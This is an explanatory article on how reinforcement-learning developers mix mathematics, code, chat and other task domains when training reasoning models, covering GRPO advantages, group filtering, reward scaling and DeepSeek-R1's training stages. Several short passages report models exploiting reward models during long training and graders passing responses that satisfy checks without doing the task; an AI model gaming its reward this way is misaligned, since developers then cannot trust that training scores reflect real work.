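# Mixing mathematics, code, chat and other tasks in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

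## How reinforcement learning trains a model on several kinds of task

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a large language model. Before it begins, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), and developers have usually trained it to imitate good answers to sample requests (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own responses, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers rely heavily on this stage for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

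The training prompts fall into domains, which are families of tasks that share a kind of prompt and a way of grading. Examples are mathematics problems with a known answer, programming problems with tests, and requests for a short story. The data mixture is the choice of how many prompts each domain gets and when the model practises on them. Its effect on the model depends on how a single training step is computed.

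### One training step

Many open recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the algorithm in 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company then used it to train its reasoning models. Each step took 32 questions and drew 16 responses to each, 512 in all. A complete response is called a rollout, and the 16 rollouts on one question form a group. The grader gave every rollout a reward. In mathematics, this was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with a further reward for correct formatting.

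The raw reward does not drive the update. What counts is how a rollout did against the rest of its own group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

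Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. Each correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the model instead gets six of the eight right, each correct rollout gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Because the advantages sum to zero, the rarer outcome always gets the larger weight per rollout.

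The optimiser then applies that one number to the whole rollout. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. GRPO limits the damage from any single update by clipping the change in probability once it passes a set bound and by adding a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second large model to predict how well a response will turn out. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares each response with the group's average.

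Now suppose all eight attempts are right. The mean is 1, every rollout sits exactly on it, and every advantage is zero. Eight wrong answers give the same result. Apart from the drift penalty, the prompt changes nothing in the model, although it cost as much to run as any other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update points from the wrong rollouts towards the correct ones, and the multiplier on that direction is

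$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is simply the group's standard deviation. For eight rollouts it is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.43 when two are, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none or all are. A group with no success offers nothing to move towards, and a group with no failure offers nothing to move away from.

Unanimous groups are common. If the grader accepts any one rollout with probability p, the pass rate, then a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. At G = 8, that is under 1% for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, and calculated that 44% of groups of this size would be unanimous. The percentage would differ for a stronger or weaker model, because its solve rates would differ.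 A common remedy, from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is to discard prompts whose sampled rollouts all pass or all fail and draw new prompts until the batch is full.

### Verifiers and reward models

The grader is either a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks a response against a known answer, a set of tests or stated constraints. When verifiers supply the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No verifier exists for a prompt like "write my sister a funny birthday poem", so for such prompts developers use a reward model, a neural network trained to score responses.

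In the usual method, described by Wang and colleagues, a reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training adjusts its scores so that the difference between them predicts which response was preferred. People supplied the preferences in the early systems, but DeepSeek mostly used a model instead. Guo and colleagues had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times with the order shuffled and kept only pairs with a clear average margin, which left 66,000 pairs. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

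A verifier applies a fixed rule, so it errs where the rule doesn't cover what the developer cares about. A reward model makes a prediction, which can be wrong on any response but is most likely to be wrong on responses unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues recount an example from Anthropic's work in 2022. A preference model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did worse than chance at picking the more harmless response, and one trained only on comparisons of harmlessness did worse than chance at picking the more helpful response. A model trained on both kinds of comparison could do both. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found that reward models were too easy to exploit over long training.

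Unlike a check for right or wrong answers, a reward model returns a decimal number, so eight responses hardly ever tie and the group almost always produces a training signal. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, however small it is. Suppose two of eight chat replies score 0.52 and the other six score 0.50. Their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the mathematics example, where two answers were right and six were wrong. Any noise in the reward model's second decimal place can therefore affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Some developers leave out the division, including the Allen Institute for AI in its open model Olmo 3, though Wang and colleagues give a different reason for doing so, which is that the division gives too much weight to questions that are far too easy or far too hard.

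### The domains and what their graders miss

DeepSeek's graders covered mathematics, code, science, logic and general chat. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model at the software company ServiceNow. Their paper, *Apriel-Reasoner*, adds instruction following and tool use to these tasks.

| Domain | Typical task | Grader | What the grader misses |
|---|---|---|---|
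| Mathematics | Exam or competition problem with one final answer | Verifier extracts the answer and matches it to the reference: 1 or 0 | Bad reasoning that lands on the right answer; proofs, which have no short answer to match |
| Code | Contest problem or bug fix | Verifier runs the program on test cases: 1 if all pass, otherwise 0 | Bugs that no test triggers; code that works but nobody could maintain |
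| Science | Multiple-choice question in physics, chemistry or biology | Verifier matches the chosen option: 1 or 0 | Lucky guesses; whether the model could answer without the options |
| Logic puzzles | Sudoku, Game of 24, deductions from a list of premises | A separate program for each type of puzzle | How the model got there; problems without neat rules |
| Instruction following | A summary or story under stated limits, such as a word count | Programs check each constraint; the reward is the fraction met | Whether the summary is accurate or the story any good |
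| General chat | Creative writing, editing, role-play, factual questions | Reward model gives a score | Faults that its training comparisons did not cover |
| Tool use | Turning a request into a call to an external function | Verifier matches the function name and checks the arguments against lists of valid values | Valid arguments missing from the lists; whether the call was worth making |

The last column follows mostly from what each grader checks. It doesn't show how often each gap matters in practice, and some gaps probably matter much more than others.

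Multiple-choice questions are among the worse cases because a model can guess the right answer. Guo and colleagues used science questions with four to eight options. With four options, a model that guesses blindly gets two of eight attempts right on average, as in the worked example above. GRPO would then reinforce the chains of reasoning behind both lucky guesses, at +1.73 each. Over many prompts these updates should largely cancel, since the lucky chains have little in common, but they still add far more noise than there is in free-answer mathematics.

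In mathematics, the verifier rarely passes a wrong answer, but developers get that reliability by excluding problems that are hard to check. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training set for this reason, so its mathematics data omitted much of what mathematicians do.

Training on code depends on good tests. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, whose official tests are not public. It had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and then selected tests that caught flaws in incorrect submissions. This procedure is sensible, but it favors tests that catch mistakes earlier contestants made, and a model under training may make others.

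Instruction following is the only verifiable domain in the table that usually gives partial credit. A response that meets two of three constraints earns 0.67, so responses in a group can receive more than two different rewards. But the grader checks only the constraints, not how well the response does the underlying task. If the task is to write a summary of at most 100 words, 90 words of nonsense earn the same reward as a good 90-word summary. For tool use, Pardinas and colleagues took their data from single-turn tasks, which end once the model makes its call, so the reward does not reflect what the model would have done with the result.

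### The benchmarks

Developers measure the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that should stay out of training. Seven benchmarks appear repeatedly in papers on mixing tasks.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for school students with numerical answers. The 2025 set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems by date, which lets testers choose problems newer than a model's training data.
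- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
- IFEval tests instruction following with constraints that a program can check. Under its strict prompt-level score, a response counts only if it meets every constraint.
- IFBench works the same way with constraints unlike those in the usual training sets, to find out whether the skill carries over.
- AlpacaEval 2.0 has a language model compare each response with a reference response, and reports how often the new one wins after a correction for length.
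- ArenaHard does much the same with harder requests from real users.

AIME is a small benchmark, so its scores should be interpreted with some care. Pardinas and colleagues ran it ten times for each of two training runs and still found a standard deviation of 2.8 points. They therefore draw no strong conclusion from a 2.3-point lead over a rival model.

AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard have a different weakness, because their scores depend on a judge model's preferences. Guo and colleagues used the ArenaHard prompt format when they had DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of responses for DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model. Some of the gain they report on ArenaHard may therefore come from fitting that style of judging.

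### Why developers mix domains

The clearest case for mixing tasks comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks alone, starting from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it was much weaker outside reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute its "limited performance in broader areas such as writing and open-domain question answering" to the narrow focus of the training.

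DeepSeek-R1, the successor, went through several stages that added general data. Its scores differ from R1-Zero's mainly where one would expect.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 92.3 |

Mathematics scores barely changed, while scores for instruction following and chat rose by 37 to 63 points. The GPQA Diamond score fell by about four points, which may be due to the broader training or to the other changes in the recipe.

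This comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing tasks in reinforcement learning. Much of the difference came from supervised fine-tuning, as IFEval had already reached 71.7 at the first intermediate checkpoint, before any reinforcement learning on general prompts. The last stage, which mixed reasoning and general prompts, raised AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6, but DeepSeek reports no parallel run with the same number of steps on reasoning prompts alone. The comparison does support the weaker claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic did not by itself produce a good writer or a model that reliably follows instructions, and that DeepSeek had to train those skills separately.

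For chat, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning against preference scores for only a few hundred steps, because with longer training the model being trained began to exploit the reward model that produced the scores.

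## What a mixture ratio controls, from prompts to learning signal

Developers usually state a mixture as percentages. Pardinas and colleagues, for example, tried several mixtures and settled on 40% mathematics, 25% code, 15% logic puzzles, 10% instruction following and 10% function calling (their tool-use domain). Each percentage is a target share, which sets the proportion of training prompts that come from that domain. A domain's effective share is the proportion of the learning signal it supplies, and this can differ from its target share by a factor of ten.

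### The objective

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write the aim of multi-domain training as a weighted sum:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha_d \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_d,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R_d(x, y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt from domain d, y for the model's response and R_d for the reward from that domain's grader. The target shares α_d add up to one.

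Nominally, α_d sets the relative value of reward in different tasks. With 40% mathematics and 10% instruction following, one extra point of average reward in mathematics counts as much as four extra points in instruction following. Actual training departs from this ratio because several steps between the choice of α_d and the weight update can each change the mixture. The system samples prompts, waits for rollouts to finish, drops groups with no reward differences, weights responses by a rule that may depend on their length, and rescales the rewards.

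Sampling is the simplest of them if the developer draws the domain first and then the prompt. If the developer pools all the datasets, their sizes set the mixture. Pardinas and colleagues had about 129,000 mathematics problems, 95,000 instruction-following prompts, 24,000 coding problems, 12,000 logic puzzles and 4,000 function-calling tasks. Pooling them would have produced 49% mathematics, 36% instruction following and under 2% function calling. Drawing the domain first avoids this, but training then repeats prompts from the small datasets. By step 250, their Apriel-Reasoner run had completed 683,000 rollouts in groups of eight, or about 85,000 groups. About 8,500 groups came from the 4,000 function-calling tasks, so each task came up about twice on average. Mathematics supplied about 34,000 groups, far fewer than the 129,000 problems available.

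### From sampled prompts to finished rollouts

Many training systems generate rollouts and update the model at the same time, so the optimiser works with whichever rollouts are ready. Coding problems often need long responses, and the code must then be run against tests, while a program can check a mathematics answer almost at once. Domains that finish quickly are therefore overrepresented at first. In the first logged window of the Apriel-Reasoner run, which covered 2,928 completed rollouts, function calling supplied 20.5% of the rollouts against a target of 10%, and logic 5.7% against a target of 15%.

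Pardinas and colleagues correct for this with an adaptive sampler, which changes the odds of drawing each domain according to what has finished so far. Let n_d be the number of completed rollouts from domain d and N the total. The sampler computes a correction factor

$$c_d = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\alpha_d}{n_d / N},\; 0.1,\; 10\right)$$

and draws the next prompt from domain d with probability

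$$q_d = \frac{\alpha_d \, c_d}{\sum_j \alpha_j \, c_j}$$

The clip keeps the factor between 0.1 and 10, and the factor is 10 for a domain with no completions yet. The sampler uses the plain target shares until 50 rollouts have finished.

With the shares from the first window, function calling would get a factor of 10/20.5 = 0.49 and logic a factor of 15/5.7 = 2.63. If the other three domains were close to their targets, the sampler would draw function calling about 4% of the time and logic about 33%. Both rates would move back towards their targets as the totals evened out. By step 250, the cumulative shares differed from their targets by 0.027 percentage points on average, and the largest gap was 0.05 points, in mathematics.

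The logged mixture matched the target, but we can't tell from the log how much of the correction came from the sampler. Even with fixed odds, the cumulative shares should end up near their targets over 683,000 rollouts if the system doesn't discard slow rollouts, because those still running at the end of one window finish in a later one. The sampler probably matters most early in training. Pardinas and colleagues made no matched run with fixed odds, so the sampler's effect on accuracy is unknown. They also counted rollouts before removing groups in which every rollout got the same reward, so the sampler doesn't control the mixture left after that removal.

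### How filtering changes the mixture

Filtering then removes unanimous groups, which occur with the probability given earlier, p^G + (1−p)^G. This probability is the same for pass rates of 5% and 95%. Filtering therefore shrinks a domain the model has nearly mastered, which a developer may welcome, but it shrinks a domain the model can barely do by just as much.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a batch of 100 prompts has the following contents, with eight rollouts per prompt and every reward either 0 or 1:

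- 40 mathematics prompts with a pass rate of 0.5 and responses of 10,000 tokens
- 40 instruction-following prompts with a pass rate of 0.95 and responses of 1,000 tokens
- 20 code prompts with a pass rate of 0.05 and responses of 15,000 tokens

The probability of discarding a group is 0.8% for mathematics and 66% for both instruction following and code. On average, 39.7 mathematics groups, 13.5 instruction-following groups and 6.7 code groups remain.

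| Share of the invented batch | Mathematics | Instruction following | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Tokens generated | 54% | 5% | 41% |
| Groups retained | 66% | 22% | 11% |
| Tokens in retained groups | 78% | 3% | 20% |

Code is expensive here. It takes 41% of the generation work and supplies 11% of the retained groups.

The shares would also change during training even if the targets stayed fixed. If the pass rate rose to 0.9 in mathematics and 0.2 in code, the retained groups would be 43% mathematics, 25% instruction following and 31% code. Some drift is likely in practice, because *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts with every rollout correct kept growing during training.

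The example gives every prompt in a domain the same pass rate, but pass rates vary within real domains. A domain in which half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.95 and half have 0.05 averages 0.5, like mathematics in the example, yet it loses 66% of its groups. To predict the mixture, a developer therefore needs to know the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines for any kind of reward. Larger groups are discarded less often. At a pass rate of 0.95, moving from 8 rollouts to 16 cuts the discard rate from 66% to 44% but doubles the compute per prompt.

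Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, measured the gap between a task's target share of the prompts and its share after filtering. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on three kinds of puzzle: Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra (logic grids) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). In one run, an algorithm that favours tasks the model does poorly on gave ARC a weight of about 0.80. ARC made up only about 0.45 of the prompts left after filtering, because many of its prompts were removed when all the sampled answers received the same reward.

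Their remedy is a ratio-preserving sampler, which applies the target shares to the retained groups. For each batch, it sets a quota of usable groups for each task, draws extra prompts from tasks that lose many groups, and keeps drawing until it meets the quotas or reaches a retry limit. With equal weights on the three tasks, the sampler reached 54.6% accuracy on the worst task and 68.9% on average, compared with 52.6% and 65.2% for DAPO, which filters without enforcing ratios. Each task had 200 test problems, so the two-point difference on the worst task amounts to four problems. The evidence that the sampler restores the intended mixture is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

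Restoring the mixture takes extra computation. In the invented batch, retaining 100 groups in any proportion requires about 167 prompts. Retaining 100 in the 40/40/20 split requires about 219, and most of the extra prompts are instruction-following prompts that the model already answers well or code prompts that it nearly always fails. Ramesh and colleagues found that their full method, which also adjusts the task weights, took about 10% more time per step than DAPO.

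### When response length matters

Response length affects the mixture only under some loss functions. GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so a 1,000-token reply and a 15,000-token program carry equal weight. *DAPO* replaced it with a token-level loss, which averages over all tokens directly. It made the change because very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition that the original loss penalised too weakly, not to adjust the mixture. *HISPO* (2026) points out that the token-level loss gives longer-than-average responses a larger share of the total gradient.

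Whether this moves weight between domains depends on which tokens the divisor counts. In DAPO's formula, it counts the tokens in one group, so weight shifts only among responses to the same prompt. Yu and colleagues divide by the tokens in the whole mixed batch, so a domain with long responses gains weight at the expense of one with short responses. The last row of the table then applies, and instruction following would supply 40% of the prompts but 3% of the tokens in the loss. Two teams could both report the same target shares and a token-level loss, yet train on quite different mixtures.

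Apriel-Reasoner uses a different algorithm, GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens and weights each response equally, so the share of retained groups is the better guide to each domain's learning signal. Response length still has an indirect effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that averaging within a response gives each token in a short response more weight, so correct answers push the model towards shorter responses and wrong answers towards longer ones, more strongly in GSPO than in GRPO. By this explanation, responses should shorten in domains with high pass rates and lengthen in domains with low ones, which would change how long each domain's rollouts take to finish.

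### How reward scaling treats different graders

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the scale of the reward does not affect the advantages. The table shows the advantages for four invented pairs of rewards, where two of eight responses earn the higher reward and the other six earn the lower one.

| Grader | Rewards (two responses / six responses) | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
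|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, right or wrong | 1 / 0 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| Verifier, fraction of three constraints met | 1 / 0.67 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.25 / −0.08 |
| Reward model with scores from 0 to 1 | 0.52 / 0.50 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.015 / −0.005 |
| Reward model with unbounded scores | 8 / 4 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +3 / −1 |

When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, doubling all the rewards in a domain has no effect, because the standard deviation doubles as well. To emphasise that domain, the developer has to change the number of prompts or weight the loss directly.

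A small difference in reward can also affect the update as much as a large one. Ramesh and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. In their three-task experiment they kept only groups that contained both correct and incorrect answers, but in a larger nine-task experiment they also kept groups whose rewards differed for other reasons. If all eight answers in such a group were wrong and two had the right format, those two would each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only correct answers. A domain can therefore pass the filter and take up part of the update while the model learns only formatting from it.

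With binary rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. In the invented batch, weighting each retained group by the multiplier that Bay and Yearick derived, and each response equally, changes the split from 66/22/11 to about 72/18/9. Without division, the multiplier becomes the square of the standard deviation, and the split is about 78/15/7. Among domains with binary rewards, dividing or not changes the shares by a few percentage points, less than filtering or length can.

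The choice matters far more when a mixture combines verifiers with reward models. Without division, the advantages in the last column of the table differ by a factor of 200, and a reward model with a wide range of scores could outweigh every verifier in the batch. One compromise, EMA-GRPO, divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation for the whole task. A group with unusually small reward differences then gets small advantages, while tasks with different reward scales become roughly comparable. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) argues that such methods only shift and stretch the rewards, so extreme values and gaps in scale between tasks remain. It proposes converting rewards to ranks instead. The objection is right about extreme values but seems too sweeping about gaps in scale, since dividing by the group's own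 standard deviation gives every group the same spread.

Division gives no protection when a developer adds several rewards together for the same response, because it acts on the sum. *FLOORA* (2026) describes training a model for architectural design by adding unbounded scores from a reward model to scores between 0 and 1 from verifiers for geometry and function. Without normalisation, the reward-model score grew much larger than the verifiable rewards, and geometric correctness and functional compliance stayed substantially worse than in the normalised runs. Moderate normalisation of the reward-model score fixed the problem in a 0.6-billion-parameter model across three training seeds.

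### What the gradients themselves show

Counts of groups and tokens only approximate a domain's influence, which depends on the gradient (the direction and size of the change that its rollouts produce in the weights). Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured these gradients in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They sampled tasks with equal probability and trained with standard GRPO, so the advantages were already on a common scale. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared size of the gradient was still up to 15 times larger for code than for the mathematics problems (about 4 times without squaring). In a separate mixture of three mathematics datasets, it was up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for the others (about 6 times without squaring).

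Code had the largest gradients of the four tasks in its mixture but among the smallest gains in reward, so larger gradients did not mean faster learning. Wu and colleagues checked whether advantages, rewards or the lengths of prompts and responses could explain the differences between tasks, and none did. When they sampled tasks in proportion to gradient size, average accuracy was lower than with equal sampling in five of six comparisons, though several of the drops were small. A developer therefore can't work out effective shares from the usual training logs, and gradient sizes alone would not show which domain needs more practice.

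Gradients also have a direction, so practice in one domain can help or hurt another. Suppose the optimiser takes a small step of size η along the weighted gradients in a batch. Yu and colleagues show that the loss on prompt i then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta \Big( w_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j \, g_i \cdot g_j \Big)$$

where g is a prompt's gradient and w its weight in the batch. The first term is the prompt's effect on its own loss. In the sum, a positive product means that prompt j's update also reduces the loss on prompt i, and a negative product means that it increases it. Across five domains the sum was close to zero, but its positive and negative parts were each sizeable. Some earlier methods suppress interactions between domains, and Yu and colleagues argue that this discards the help along with the harm.

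Their own method, Multi-domain Contrastive Policy Optimization (MCPO), leaves the target shares alone and changes the update. It cuts each response into segments at tokens where the model was especially uncertain about what came next, since these often mark a turn in the reasoning. For two segments u and v from different prompts, it estimates the score κ = g_u · g_v, which is positive when learning from one helps with the other. It keeps the strongest fifth of the positive pairs and the strongest fifth of the negative pairs, then adds this term to the ordinary loss, averaged over segments u:

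$$-\log \frac{\sum_{v \in P_u} \exp(\kappa_{uv}/\tau)}{\sum_{v \in P_u \cup N_u} \exp(\kappa_{uv}/\tau)}$$

P_u contains the segments that help u, N_u contains those that interfere with it, and τ controls how much the largest scores dominate. The term falls as the helpful scores rise relative to the harmful ones. MCPO computes it once for pairs from different domains and once for pairs within a domain. Using full gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, so MCPO uses an approximation, but the extra term still adds computation.

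Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 prompts from mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety. Averaged over ten benchmarks and three training seeds, DAPO alone scored 52.66 on this mixture, and combining it with MCPO raised the score to 56.58. The best competing multi-domain method scored 53.41. Training on each domain separately with DAPO gave an average of 55.53, lower than MCPO's, although separate training was slightly better on tool use.

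MCPO's improvement over ordinary mixed training looks solid, because the averages varied by less than one point between seeds for both methods and a similar gain appeared on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its lead over separate training is less certain. Yu and colleagues tried six limits on the number of segments per response, and the headline result uses the limit that scored best on the benchmarks themselves, 16. MCPO beat ordinary mixed training at all six limits but beat separate training only at 16 and 24.

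## How DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Tulu 3 ordered their training data

Target shares describe a single training run, but developers usually train a reasoning model in several stages and change the data each time, so a domain can be absent from one stage and dominate the next. Tulu 3 from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 from Alibaba, all published between November 2024 and May 2025, arranged their stages differently. These recipes are now dated, but DeepSeek and Alibaba published scores for checkpoints saved between stages, so we can examine what each stage did.

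### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and named the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Stage | Data | What scored or selected the responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start (supervised) | Thousands of long chains of reasoning in a conversational style | Filters for correctness and readability, then human checks | Dev1 |
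| First reinforcement learning | Reasoning prompts | Verifiers, plus a reward for keeping to one language | Dev2 |
| Second supervised fine-tuning | 804,745 samples, 177,812 of them general | Verifiers, or DeepSeek-V3 comparing the response with a reference answer, for the reasoning samples | Dev3 |
| Second reinforcement learning | Reasoning prompts, joined by general prompts in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Verifiers, two reward models and the language reward | DeepSeek-R1 |

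DeepSeek used the cold start mainly to shape how the model's reasoning would read to users. It sampled several chains of reasoning per prompt from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational, first-person style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked its output. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive product-driven, since users find this style more engaging, and warns that it may also lead them to trust the model too much.

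In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used only prompts whose answers a program could check. It also rewarded the model for reasoning in the target language, whether or not the answer was correct, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. This reward is the fraction of words in the chain that belong to the target language. When DeepSeek tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read.

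For the second supervised stage, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rather than continuing from Dev2, and trained it for two to three passes over the new samples. DeepSeek used Dev2 only to generate data for this stage. Dev2 answered each reasoning prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept the correct responses, which produced about 600,000 samples. When a program could not check the answer to a prompt, DeepSeek-V3 compared each response with a reference answer.

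The other 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also added software engineering samples, such as program repair and web development. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote out reasoning before the answer, but it did not do so for simple greetings.

The last stage returned to reinforcement learning. It used a lower sampling temperature, which makes responses less random, because higher temperatures made the text incoherent. Verifiers still scored responses to reasoning prompts. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and that set's reward model scored the response. The helpfulness model received only the final answer, while the safety model also received the reasoning.

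### How much general data the model saw

DeepSeek lists the prompts available for reinforcement learning and the samples used in the second supervised stage. The token shares below are calculated from its average response lengths.

| Domain | Reinforcement learning prompts | Share of prompts | Fine-tuning samples | Share of samples | Share of fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 18% | 395,285 | 49% | 56% |
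| Code | 17,000 | 12% | 211,129 | 26% | 36% |
| Science | 22,000 | 15% | 10,124 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10% | 10,395 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 66,000 | 45% | 177,812 | 22% | 6% |

Two of the prompt counts differ between DeepSeek's table and its text. The table gives 17,000 code prompts, covering both contest problems and bug fixes, but the text gives 17,000 contest problems "along with 8k bug fixing problems". The table also gives 66,000 helpfulness and harmlessness prompts combined, but the text gives 66,000 for helpfulness and another 12,000 for harmlessness. General prompts make up between 43% and 49% of the pool, depending on which figures are right.

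The model's actual exposure to general prompts was much lower. The second reinforcement learning stage kept most settings from the first, which used 32 questions per step. If that number stayed the same, the whole stage used 54,400 questions, and the last 400 steps used 12,800. If those steps drew from the pool in proportion, general prompts made up about 11% of the stage's questions. Even if those steps used only general prompts, the share would be 24%. Either way, at least four-fifths of the 66,000 general prompts would have gone unused in this stage. DeepSeek kept the stage short to limit exploitation of the reward model.

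The pool's size also doesn't match the description of R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions, or 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek equates to 1.6 passes over the data. That implies about 208,000 distinct questions, but the table lists 80,000 reasoning prompts. Perhaps R1-Zero used a larger set, or the two parts of the paper count differently. Either way, the published pool is a rough guide to what the models were trained on.

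General data was a larger part of the supervised stage, but how much larger depends on whether we count samples or tokens. It made up 22% of the samples, but each averaged 1,420 tokens, compared with 6,094 in mathematics and 7,436 in code. If the loss weighted every token equally, as is common in supervised fine-tuning, general tasks supplied about 6% of the loss.

Some domains were nearly or entirely missing from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took long enough to slow training. In this case, grading time seems to have limited the mixture more than any view about the best proportions.

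### What changed between DeepSeek's checkpoints

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
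| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev3 each started from the same pretrained model, so the columns of this table don't show one model's progress from left to right. Reinforcement learning turned Dev1 into Dev2 and Dev3 into DeepSeek-R1, and these are the only neighbouring columns that show the same weights before and after a stage of training.

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 used only verifiable reasoning prompts. It raised scores by 15 points on AIME, 6 on LiveCodeBench and 4.6 on GPQA Diamond. IFEval barely changed, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. As with R1-Zero, training on reasoning did little to improve chat or instruction following.

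From Dev3 to the final model, the pattern was almost the opposite. AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7. The first 1,300 steps of this stage used no general prompts, and the earlier reasoning stage had improved chat scores only a little, so most of the gain in chat probably came from the last 400 steps. DeepSeek's table doesn't include scores at step 1,300, which would show whether it did.

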